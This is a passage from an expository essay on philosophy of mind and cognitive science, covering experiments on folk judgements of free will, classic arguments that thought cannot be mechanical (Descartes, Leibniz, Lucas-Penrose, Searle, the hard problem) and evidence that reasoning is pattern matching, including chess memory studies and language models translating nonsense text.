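| Ertans can act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Ertans deserve credit or blame | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The Ertans' decisions are fully caused in both versions, so full causation alone cannot explain the difference. The samples are small, but Cova and Kitano report that Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran replicated the results in 2007 with 1,124 undergraduates.

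The size of the original difference is less certain than the table suggests. Nahmias counted only the 49 students who had not taken a college philosophy course and who correctly answered questions checking that they understood the causation in the story. About a third of those who read the neural version failed the checks, and 75% of these said that the Ertans had free will. Many of them explained that the Ertans were like us, and that brain chemistry and genes cannot explain everything we do, which shows that some readers rejected the story instead of judging what would follow from it. Including everyone who failed the checks would raise the neural version's figure from 18% to about 37%, still far below the figure for the psychological version. Nahmias acknowledged that other readers may have accepted the psychological version only because they tacitly assumed that Ertans choose their thoughts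 and plans freely.

Later work supports his explanation more directly. Nahmias and Murray gave 249 people stories about worlds in which everything has a cause. They asked whether people in those worlds have free will and responsibility, and whether their beliefs and desires affect what they do. According to Cova and Kitano, participants who denied free will and responsibility were far more likely to think that mental states had no effect.

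One study appears to be a counterexample. De Brigard and his colleagues (2009) told 60 students about Dennis, who punches a jogger because of an illness that makes him uncontrollably aggressive. Some read that the illness was psychological and others that it was neurological, and both groups rated his responsibility at 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Cova and Kitano reply that an uncontrollable illness is not one of Dennis's reasons, whether it is called psychological or neurological. Their reply seems right. The Erta study compared brain processes with thoughts and plans, while the Dennis study compared two kinds of cause, neither of which includes what Dennis thought worth doing.

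*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* (Thompson and Nahmias, 2013) states the idea as a principle: people judge an action unfree when they think factors other than the agent's reasons fully caused it. This predicts that brain science as such should not trouble them, and another result in the paper agrees. If ordinary people believed in a self beyond the brain, they should say that nobody could ever predict decisions from brain imaging, or that such a technology would rule out free will if it existed. Most people who read a detailed description of the technology said neither.

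These studies concern what people infer from an explanation, and a majority could be wrong about what a neural explanation rules out. But they suggest an answer to Malcolm's question about his own reaction. The neural version of the Erta story does not mention thoughts or plans, and many readers seem to have concluded that these had no effect. Leaving the woman's belief out of a description of her brain is not evidence that the belief did nothing, just as a list of cells in the Game of Life can describe a glider without mentioning it.

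## Arguments that mechanism cannot be the whole account

Malcolm and Kim asked what would follow from a complete physical account of human action. Other philosophers have argued that no such account of thought is possible because people have some feature that no arrangement of parts could produce, though they disagree about what that feature is.

### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes described animals as machines and claimed that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one. He thought there were two ways to tell a mechanical human from a real one.

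Descartes argued first from speech. He allowed that a machine might utter words when something acted on its body. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can. His second argument was from general competence. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in any situation. He judged it impossible in practice for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life, and concluded that the rational soul could not come from matter.

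Descartes's talking machine works like the stored list of stamp problems, with one response for each stimulus. A language model instead computes its reply from all the text so far, so it can respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Language models also do well on much of Descartes's second test. The same parameters translate letters, write programs and explain tax rules, and nobody built a separate organ for each task. Their competence is uneven, though, and a chatbot doesn't have to handle physical situations such as crossing a road or calming a crying child.

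Descartes's claim was about what a machine's parts could do, however they came to be arranged, so language models count against it even if their flexibility comes from the human writing they learned from. One can conclude either that the models have reason or that fluent conversation was never good evidence of it. In both cases, the flexibility of human speech no longer shows that something other than a mechanism produces it.

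### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception, his term for any inner representation of things, conscious or not. He concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

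The walk through the mill proves little by itself. Paul Lodge points out in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that it adds no premise to the argument and only illustrates what a mechanist of Leibniz's time could use to explain thought, namely size, shape and motion. The philosopher John Searle objected that the same reasoning would show that water molecules cannot explain why water is liquid (quoted in Feser 2011). A visitor walking among the molecules would also find only pieces pushing one another, because no single molecule is liquid. Marr's cash register is a closer analogy to thought. Someone inside a mill-sized mechanical register would see wheels turning but no addition until she learned which wheel positions stood for which numbers.

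McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, agrees that the mind is an aspect of the brain but doubts Searle's comparison of the mind to the liquidity of water. If water molecules slide past one another while staying close together, it follows that the water will flow. Nobody can yet show in the same way how thinking follows from what neurons do.

Leibniz sometimes distinguished between lacking an explanation and showing that none is possible. In 1702 he wrote that being unable to conceive of something proves nothing unless one shows where it "conflicts with reason". Yet according to Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, he relied on just such an inability in the *New Essays*, arguing that shapes and motions do not combine to produce thought because we cannot conceive of them doing so. A nearby passage rejects gravity on similar grounds, because nobody could explain mechanically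 how one body attracts another. Physicists accepted gravity anyway, which meant giving up the idea that bodies act only by pushing. This suggests that Leibniz's idea of matter was too narrow to support conclusions about what matter can do.

Leibniz had another reason for denying that machines can perceive. A mirror can represent a person accurately, but it doesn't perceive her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that, for him, different parts of the mirror represent different parts of her body, and nothing unites these representations. Perception has to unite them, and Leibniz thought that only something without parts could do so. Duncan notes that this could not have persuaded the materialist John Toland, whom Leibniz was answering, since no materialist would grant that only a thing without parts can perceive. Also, the parts of a brain affect one another,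 unlike those of a mirror. People recognise a face by the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth, so their response depends on the whole pattern, even though no single part of the brain need contain all of it.

Lodge finds another argument in some of Leibniz's other writings, which is that perceiving is an activity, while matter is passive and moves only when something moves it. This argument also depends on a view of matter that physicists have abandoned. So Leibniz's mill example shows that we would not see thought by examining the parts one at a time, but it does not rule out that the parts could produce thought.

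### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) tried to use a theorem of mathematical logic to prove that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what a system can prove. Lucas argued that any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, with its built-in assumptions as the axioms and its operations as the rules.

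1. Take any consistent system S that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, which amounts to "S cannot prove G".
2. Suppose S could prove G. S is able to check proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. But this is the denial of G, so S would contradict itself.
3. Since S is consistent, it cannot prove G.
4. That is exactly what G claims, so G is true.
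5. Now suppose that S captures everything a certain mathematician can establish. She can follow these steps and see that G is true, but S cannot prove it. So S does not capture her mind after all, and the same goes for any other machine.

Adding the Gödel sentence G as an axiom does not help the mechanist, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable statement. Lucas argued that building a machine that keeps applying Gödel's method to itself does not help either, because the machine still follows some finite rule, so there is again a truth it cannot prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must name one definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

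The weak point is the assumption that S is consistent. The reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S itself can prove that much. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. S would be an enormous program that reproduced everything she would ever accept as proved, and she would have no obvious way to tell whether it contained a hidden contradiction. If she can't tell, she is no better off than the machine, because both can establish only that G is true if S is consistent.

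Lucas knew of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. He also discussed Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines, and answered that an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people reject most statements and treat their contradictions as mistakes to correct. He added that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think, and that informal arguments can support this assumption where a formal proof is impossible.

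But people can hold contradictory principles for a long time without noticing. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which seemed to be common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. The mathematicians who trusted it did not assert every statement. Assuming that one is consistent is also different from seeing that one is. A machine could likewise conclude that G is true if it assumed that S is consistent.

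In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a counterexample along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but nobody would conclude from this that other people have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

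One version of the argument in Penrose's 1994 book assumes that mathematicians know their own methods are sound, meaning that the methods never lead to false conclusions. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematician is a machine. So the contradiction Penrose derived is a reason to give up the assumption, not to deny that mathematicians are machines.

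The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that a successful argument of this kind would refute the theory that the mind is a computer. It would not show that thought has no physical mechanism. Penrose thought that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate, but such a brain would still work through its parts. The argument concerns what people could establish in principle, and does not limit which ordinary theorems a machine might discover.

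### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even if a program could answer questions as well as any person, this would not mean it understood them. He began with a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program used stored information about restaurants to answer questions whose answers the story did not state, such as whether the man ate the hamburger. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

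Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to decide which symbols to pass back. Without knowing it, he is receiving stories and questions and returning answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

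John Searle held that "only a machine could think" and that people are such machines, but that nothing understands *just because* it runs the right program. So he was not arguing against mechanism as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes him as trying to show something broader, that digital computers cannot understand language or think.

The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as the charge that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

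This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process inside him does either. But processes inside people often do things that the people themselves can't. Few of us could use the slight difference between the images in our two eyes to calculate how far away a tree is, yet our visual systems use that difference all day. If someone asks the man in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, he produces the right answer, but if someone asks him in English what the conversation was about, he has no idea. The processes behind the two answers share little information, so his ignorance in English is weak evidence about what happens when he answers in Chinese.

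Searle objected that those who said the whole Chinese room system understands had no evidence except its correct answers, when the dispute was over whether correct answers are enough. He also objected that the stomach processes information at some level of description, so by their standard it would understand things too. This objection is weaker, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story as the system can.

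Searle's reply to Leibniz also counts against his confidence about the room. He said that looking for liquidity in individual molecules is looking at the wrong level, and the man in the room is likewise one component among several. Searle could answer that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding, while we have no such knowledge about programs. This is a fair point, but it relies on our knowledge of brains rather than on the story of the room.

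Other critics suggested that the symbols mean nothing to the man because nothing connects them to hamburgers. They proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving arms. Searle replied that a man doing the computer's job inside the robot would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. When critics proposed simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagined a man operating water pipes and valves in the same pattern, and said that the pipes lacked the brain's "causal powers". He thought that whether other materials could have these powers was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. However, he didn't say which properties of neurons matter, so we can't use his argument to check whether a given machine has them.

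### Explaining functions and explaining experience

Suppose a neuroscientist could explain how a woman who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away, remembers the pan and warns her son about it. We might still ask why it hurt. Joseph Levine called this problem the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He thought that once we know how moving molecules make a thermometer rise and butter melt, nothing about heat remains to be explained. An account of nerve fibres explains what pain makes people do, but it seems to leave out how pain feels. Levine concluded that we don't understand how pain could be physical, not that it isn't.

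In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers distinguished the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" problem. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, combines information and reports on its own states. They are difficult in practice, but each is about how the brain performs some function, so finding the mechanism solves it. The hard problem is why performing these functions comes with any experience at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Leibniz's mill is a more general version of this problem.

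In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that experience is not physical. He asked readers to conceive of a zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. He argued that if this idea contains no contradiction, zombies are possible, so the physical facts alone don't determine whether anyone has experiences.

Critics reply that people can conceive of impossible things. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that contains no hydrogen. Chalmers answers that she is imagining some other liquid that looks like water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. Many materialists respond that we have two ways of thinking about one brain state, by studying it from outside and by being in it. These ways of thinking are so different that no analysis of them could reveal that they are about the same thing. If so, zombies would be conceivable but impossible,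 and the gap would be in our concepts.

### Does understanding have a feeling?

These examples involve pain, but Galen Strawson argues in *Mental Reality* (1994) that experience matters to reasoning too. He imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different because only Jacques understands. Strawson concludes that there is an experience of understanding in addition to the experience of hearing sounds.

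One reply is that the men don't hear quite the same thing. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream, and the news may worry Jacques or bring images to mind. A sentence with two meanings avoids part of this difficulty. "I saw her duck" sounds the same whether the listener takes "duck" to mean a bird or lowering her head, but the two readings feel different. The listener may still picture a different scene for each meaning, so the example doesn't settle whether the understanding itself has a feel.

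Even if it does, the feeling isn't enough for understanding. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a pupil who suddenly feels that he can continue a series of numbers. If the pupil then writes down the wrong numbers, he had not understood the rule. A mechanism might also explain what Jacques can do afterwards, such as answering questions about the broadcast, without any reference to how listening felt to him.

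### The illusionist reply

Illusionists respond to the gap by denying that experience has any quality that mechanism cannot explain. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish argues that experiences only seem to have private, indescribable qualities, because the brain misrepresents its own activity as having them. On this view, the woman who touches the pan really is in pain, in the sense that her body is under threat and her brain is responding. Illusionists still have to explain why she is so sure that her pain has some further quality that no mechanism could account for.

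Illusionists can argue from Chalmers's own position. A zombie Chalmers would write the same books about the hard problem, and the same brain processes would explain every word. Those processes would lead people to insist on the gap whether or not it existed, so their insistence is weaker evidence for it. Chalmers accepts that the reports need explaining, but holds that people know their experiences directly rather than inferring them from what they are inclined to say.

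Strawson considers illusionism absurd, because if someone seems to be in pain then she is in pain. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but even that illusion involves an experience of a bent-looking stick. Illusionists answer that they use "seems" to mean only that the brain represents or judges something to be so. Their reply is consistent, but it is incomplete without an account of the mechanism that makes the judgement so hard to give up, and so far they have only sketches.

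### Ability, meaning and experience

Descartes and Lucas made claims about ability, which we can test against what machines and people can do. Language models are strong evidence against Descartes's claim. Lucas has not shown that people have the ability he claims for them. Searle's room concerns meaning, and no performance could refute it, because he assumed that the answers would be perfect. The explanatory gap concerns experience, as does Leibniz's mill if we read it as an early version of the hard problem. If Strawson is right, meaning and experience are not entirely separate, because a system that felt nothing would lack part of what people have when they understand.

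Even if mechanism cannot explain experience, it may still explain how well or badly people reason. A zombie copy of the woman with the umbrella would also look at the dark sky and take her umbrella. She would add 47 and 38 correctly on most days and make the same mistakes as the original woman when tired. As Chalmers accepts, the same account of the brain would explain both women's behaviour. Researchers can therefore investigate whether the mechanism behind human reasoning is pattern matching without first solving the hard problem of consciousness.

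## The case that thinking is pattern matching

Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, argued in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) that all human reasoning is pattern matching, and that this process does not itself follow logic. Each person has a repertoire of patterns, and cues in a situation trigger one of them. That pattern supplies further cues, which trigger the next. For example, a woman sees a dark sky and thinks of rain. As she passes through the hall, the thought of rain makes her think of her umbrella.

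Margolis held that following a rule is a kind of pattern recognition, whereas many theorists treat recognition as the rapid application of rules. He supported his view with an account of evolution, which Dominic Massaro describes as a ladder in a review of *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition*. A moth is on the bottom rung, flying towards a light because cells in its eyes drive its wings. Pattern recognition, learning, choice and judgement come next, followed by reasoning, which for Margolis is judgement plus language, and then by logic and mathematics. Margolis thought a new mental ability need not require a new kind of machinery, because evolution modifies what already exists. This makes his view plausible, but small changes to an old structure can also produce something that works quite differently.

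### Judgement and persistent error

Margolis's basic unit of thought is the "jump", which means reaching an interpretation after processing only some of the cues. The cover of his book shows a puzzle picture with a man hidden in it. At some point viewers simply see him, without measuring the blotches to work out where he is. Jumping is quick, but it goes wrong when the first few cues fit a pattern that the rest don't fit.

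His best worked-out example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Every card has A or D on one side and 3 or 7 on the other. People see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and choose which ones to turn over to check the rule "if A, then 3". The right answer is A and 7, because only a card with both an A and a 7 breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone. *Wason's Selection Task with a Reduced Array* (Margolis, 2000) puts the error rate at about 90%. Nearly all the mistakes concern the 3 and the 7, yet Margolis reports that a clear majority get the answer right when the experimenter removes the A and D cards.

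He explained this by supposing that people misread the question as asking which *categories* of card to inspect, such as all cards with an A on either side. Inspecting every A card would catch every card that breaks the rule, so "A" correctly answers the misread question. Some people also take "if" to mean "if and only if", so that a card with D and 3 breaks the rule too. They need to inspect the 3s as well, so they answer "A and 3". When only the 3 and the 7 are on the table, people can catch a card with A and 7 by inspecting the 7s, which is also the right answer to the intended question. On this account, people can handle the logic but go wrong earlier, by jumping to a familiar kind of question.

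Experts can make such mistakes too. In Tycho Brahe's model of the heavens, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth. Leading astronomers of his time, and historians of science ever since, believed that if solid spheres carried these bodies, the spheres of Mars and the sun would collide. Margolis (1998), in *Tycho's (Cognitive) Illusion*, claimed that the spheres would not collide and that readers of Tycho's diagram had been rotating part of it in their minds without noticing. He said the illusion disappears for good once someone watches a paper cutout of the diagram turn. If he was right, a habitual pattern can mislead even intelligent people with a strong interest in the answer.

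People also defend wrong answers after someone has shown them the mistake. Margolis distinguished "seeing-that", the quick recognition that something is so, from "reasoning-why", the slower work of giving grounds for it. He compared conscious reasoning to a baseball pitcher, who follows the catcher's signals and can at most refuse one that looks wrong. Massaro adds that participants in his own research, who had to predict which light would come on next, concluded that a random sequence was highly ordered.

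By Malle's definition, a belief that occurs to someone only after she acts was not her reason for acting, however well it fits what she did. So if Margolis is right, many sincere mentalistic explanations are false. But people also consult a forecast before deciding, and his examples don't show how often the belief comes before the decision.

### How a network settles on an answer

Margolis described jumping without building a machine that does it. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues described networks that complete a pattern from a few cues. One of them had forty units, which stood for features of rooms. A version with five units is enough to show the principle. Each unit is on or off, and a weight links each pair:

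| | Oven | Fridge | Sink | Bath | Toothbrush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | | +2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Fridge | +2 | | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sink | +1 | +1 | | +1 | +1 |
| Bath | −2 | −2 | +1 | | +2 |
| Toothbrush | −2 | −2 | +1 | +2 | |

The weight between two features is positive if they usually occur together and negative if they rarely do. A network could learn these weights from examples by raising the weight between two units whenever both are on and lowering it whenever only one is. To update a unit, we add up its weights to all the units that are currently on. The unit turns on if the total is above zero, turns off if it is below zero, and stays as it is if the total is zero.

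Suppose someone mentions an oven. We keep the oven unit on and start with the others off. The fridge's total input is +2, so it goes on. The sink now gets +1 from the oven and +1 from the fridge, so it goes on too. The bath gets −2 from the oven, −2 from the fridge and +1 from the sink, for a total of −3, so it stays off. The toothbrush also stays off, and further updates change nothing. Given only an oven, the network has filled in the rest of a kitchen, although it has no rule about kitchens and no unit that represents a kitchen.

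We can also measure how well the active units fit together:

*G* = the sum of the weights between all pairs of units that are on.

*G* is 0 when only the oven is on, 2 when the fridge is also on, and 4 when the sink is on too. Switching a unit on changes *G* by that unit's total, so the updating rule never lowers *G*. The network stops when no change to a single unit would raise *G*.

If we now release the oven unit, so that it can change like the others, and hold the toothbrush unit on, the bath's total is −2 − 2 + 1 + 2 = −1, so it stays off. The oven and the fridge each have a total of +1, so they stay on, and the network still represents a kitchen, now with a toothbrush in it. If we hold the bath on as well, the oven's total falls to −1 and it goes off. The fridge then goes off too, and the network has switched to a bathroom. If the toothbrush had been the first cue, it would have produced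 a bathroom by itself.

An interpretation can therefore persist after one contrary cue and give way after a second, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the cues arrive. Something similar could explain why people hold on to a mistaken reading and then abandon it all at once. The weights in this example were chosen to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence about brains. Transformers also combine many weak cues, but they don't settle on an interpretation in this way.

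### Chess players and fire commanders

If thinking is pattern matching, experts should differ from other people mainly in having learned more patterns. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found support for this in chess. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them. They could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master placed about two correctly, the amateur two and a half and the beginner three, so the master's memory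 in general was no better than theirs.

Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to be closely related, for instance because one stood beside the other and defended it. After a longer pause, the relation between one piece and the next was much closer to chance. Chase and Simon concluded from these pauses that players store familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that a master remembers a few chunks where a beginner remembers a few single pieces. In another test, of nine positions, the master recognised four of the games. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the others, so he was not simply remembering games he already knew.

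Textbooks treated the random-board result as a general law, although it came from one player at each skill level. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 such experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small. Stronger players recalled roughly one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions.

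The correction supports the pattern theory. A random board will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and someone who knows more groups should spot more of them. A computer simulation did recall more of the random boards as it learned more chunks from real games. Theories that masters remember the overall plan of a game have trouble explaining the masters' advantage, because a random board has no plan. Experts in other fields show a similar advantage. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined 45 studies of 1,401 people and found that more skilled people generally remembered scrambled material better. The correlation was 0.69 for music and 0.36 for programming.

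Chess players also recall real positions less well when the positions are mirrored left to right. Mirroring preserves almost every attack and defence, so it should barely affect recall if players stored only those relations. The chunks seem to be tied to particular pieces on particular squares.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how people choose actions rather than how they remember positions. He began in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires, and found that they rarely compared options. Usually they recognised the kind of fire, and an appropriate action came to mind. If they had doubts, they imagined carrying the action out, and considered another only if they foresaw a problem.

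In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as expected, and the living room was too hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire had been in a basement he did not know existed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein argues that he was responding to heat and quiet that did not fit the pattern of a small kitchen fire.

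Klein later found similar decision-making among nurses, pilots and soldiers. Surfing Complexity's *Pattern machines that we don't understand* points out that he watched and talked to experts without measuring or modelling anything in their brains. This makes Klein and Margolis harder to use together, because Margolis thought that people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable. A commander who remembers no comparison may have made one without noticing. The chess experiments don't have this weakness, because they record where the players put the pieces.

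### Making sense of nonsense

With language models, we can test how far learned patterns can go without a body or any experience of fires. In 1903 the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham made up the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". Readers don't know what a gostak is, but they can tell that it distims doshes and that there can be more than one dosh. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) made whole passages of this kind by replacing most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing", then asked language models to translate the passages into ordinary English.

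One passage came from a sports article about an American football player called Smith, whom the Pittsburgh Steelers were getting from the Miami Dolphins. The researchers used it on the day it appeared, so it could not have been in the training data of the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are some of its phrases:

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 88 receptions for 884 yards | 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | 88 receptions for 884 yards |
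| with the Dolphins | with the Phlal | with the Eagles |
| for $12 million | for $12 proose | for $12 million |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |
| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |

Gemini probably worked out much of the passage from the numbers. Few things are reported as "88 for 884" except catches and yards in a football season. If the topic is football, "$12 proose" is likely to be a salary in millions, and "the Phlal" is likely to be a team. But the passage does not contain enough information to identify the team, and Gemini chose the wrong one.

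The last row of the table shows the most serious error. The journalist argued that the Steelers might be overpaying Smith because he had just had one excellent year after seven ordinary ones. In the translation, the point is that readers should remember his steady growth. The translation kept the topic and most of the facts but reversed the argument. The random string "scrowth" happens to resemble "growth", which may have caused the error.

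Another passage shows how much one cue can change. A Reddit user had asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. The researchers then changed only the nonsense word for the country back to "Netherlands", and the new translation was about Dutch smoked beef. The first translation had said the writer looked for an answer on "Google and Wikipedia", and this phrase correctly became "English and Dutch". Similarly, one extra cue in the room network could change several other units at once.

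The researchers also tried a passage on American law with every content word replaced by BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the topic as federal law overriding state law. It wrote about cigarette packets where the original had hearing aids, but it correctly named Massachusetts, though nothing in the prompt pointed to that state. The passage comes from a published paper that may have been in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than the football article.

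Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. A database could not do what these models did, since it has no entry for "plonges". It is less clear how reliably the models do it, because the researchers present only a handful of examples and say that a full report will follow. They also score a wider set of translations from fiction, podcasts and scripts, but the score is a rough measure of similarity, and a translation could do well on it while getting the point backwards, as the football one did.

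The authors also argue that people work the same way. We can read a blurred word when the words around it are clear, and most readers can read "yuo cna raed tihs". But people seem worse than language models at recovering nonsense passages, and the authors do not know why. The translations don't reveal how the models produced them, since someone with a detailed inner model of football, with players, teams and contracts as separate parts, could use it to decode the same clues.

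### What the claim must rule out

A sceptic can object that almost anything could count as pattern matching. A pocket calculator receives "3 + 5" and returns 8. If we call "3 + 5" a pattern and 8 the response to it, the calculator matches patterns, and so does anything else that turns inputs into outputs. The claim that people think by matching patterns would then be true whatever psychologists discovered, so we would learn nothing about people from it.

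In a related complaint, Massaro said the hypothesis in Margolis's book had "no predictive power", because Margolis could find an everyday situation to justify any choice of cards in Wason's puzzle. Margolis's later article is only slightly more specific. When people read "if" as "if and only if", four of the six possible pairs of cards are correct answers to the question about categories. To explain why most people pick A and 3, Margolis has to add that the rule mentions those two cards. He uses the same idea to explain Richard Griggs's finding that most people chose D and 7 when asked which two cards "could violate the rule". Because that explanation came after the result, a real test would be to predict which cards people will choose under a new wording.

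The claim that thinking is pattern matching is meaningful only if it excludes both looking answers up in a stored list and applying rules that ignore content. The master's recall of unfamiliar games and Gemini's handling of a new article both count against lookup. The calculator applies a rule that ignores content, as Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out, but people who can say exactly what makes a number even still sometimes call 798 odd.

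Defenders of the theory must also specify, before anyone sees a response, what makes two cases alike. Otherwise they can explain any answer afterwards by saying that a person who answered correctly saw the right likeness and a person who erred saw the wrong one. Chess research meets this condition best. Its chunks are groups of pieces that recur in real games, so anyone can count how many a random board contains before a master looks at it.

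Mathematics is the hardest case for this version of the claim, since people can multiply numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. Rumelhart and his colleagues answered that people do it with pencil and paper. Someone multiplying 343 by 822 needs only to recognise that two threes are six, write the 6 in the right place and look at what to do next. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas similarly say that number systems, diagrams and language extend what a pattern-matching mind can do.

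This answer could make the claim empty again. A long enough chain of small recognitions can carry out any procedure a computer can, so if every such chain counts as pattern matching, a calculator's work does too. Defenders can avoid this by predicting where people will make mistakes. People should soon lose their place without the paper, and even with it they should make errors mostly on less familiar steps, such as 7 × 8, and seldom on 2 × 3. If someone could carry out a long procedure in her head and do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar material, that would be evidence against the defenders' view.

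## The case that thinking needs structured models and theories

Many cognitive scientists agree with Margolis and Rumelhart that a mechanism produces thought, but deny that pattern matching is enough. They hold that the mind contains structured models. In their view, people build thoughts from reusable parts, as they build sentences from words, and reason with theories about cause and effect.

### The creative aspect of language use

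In the 1950s many psychologists were behaviourists, who tried to explain speech as learned responses to stimuli. B. F. Skinner suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that the person could just as well have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or mentioned last summer's camping trip. If psychologists can identify the controlling stimulus only after hearing the remark, their theory does not predict what the person will say.

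The behaviourists had missed what Chomsky called the creative aspect of language use. In *Creative aspect of language use* (2011), a chapter that first appeared in 1966, he connects it with Descartes's study of the limits of mechanical explanation. Ordinary speech is unbounded. Anyone who can say "the umbrella in the hall" can also say "the umbrella in the hall of the house by the station", and no rule of English limits how long the phrase can get. A speaker's surroundings and bodily state do not determine what she will say, yet her words usually suit the situation, so they are not random.

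People can say an unlimited number of different sentences, which made a strong case for inner rules. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that links between stimuli and responses seemed unable to account for how people understand sentences they have never come across. Chomsky, Fodor and others concluded that people must have an inner system that works out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. But a grammar that permits endless remarks about a painting doesn't explain how a speaker chooses one that suits the moment, and Chomsky himself has doubted that science can explain this.

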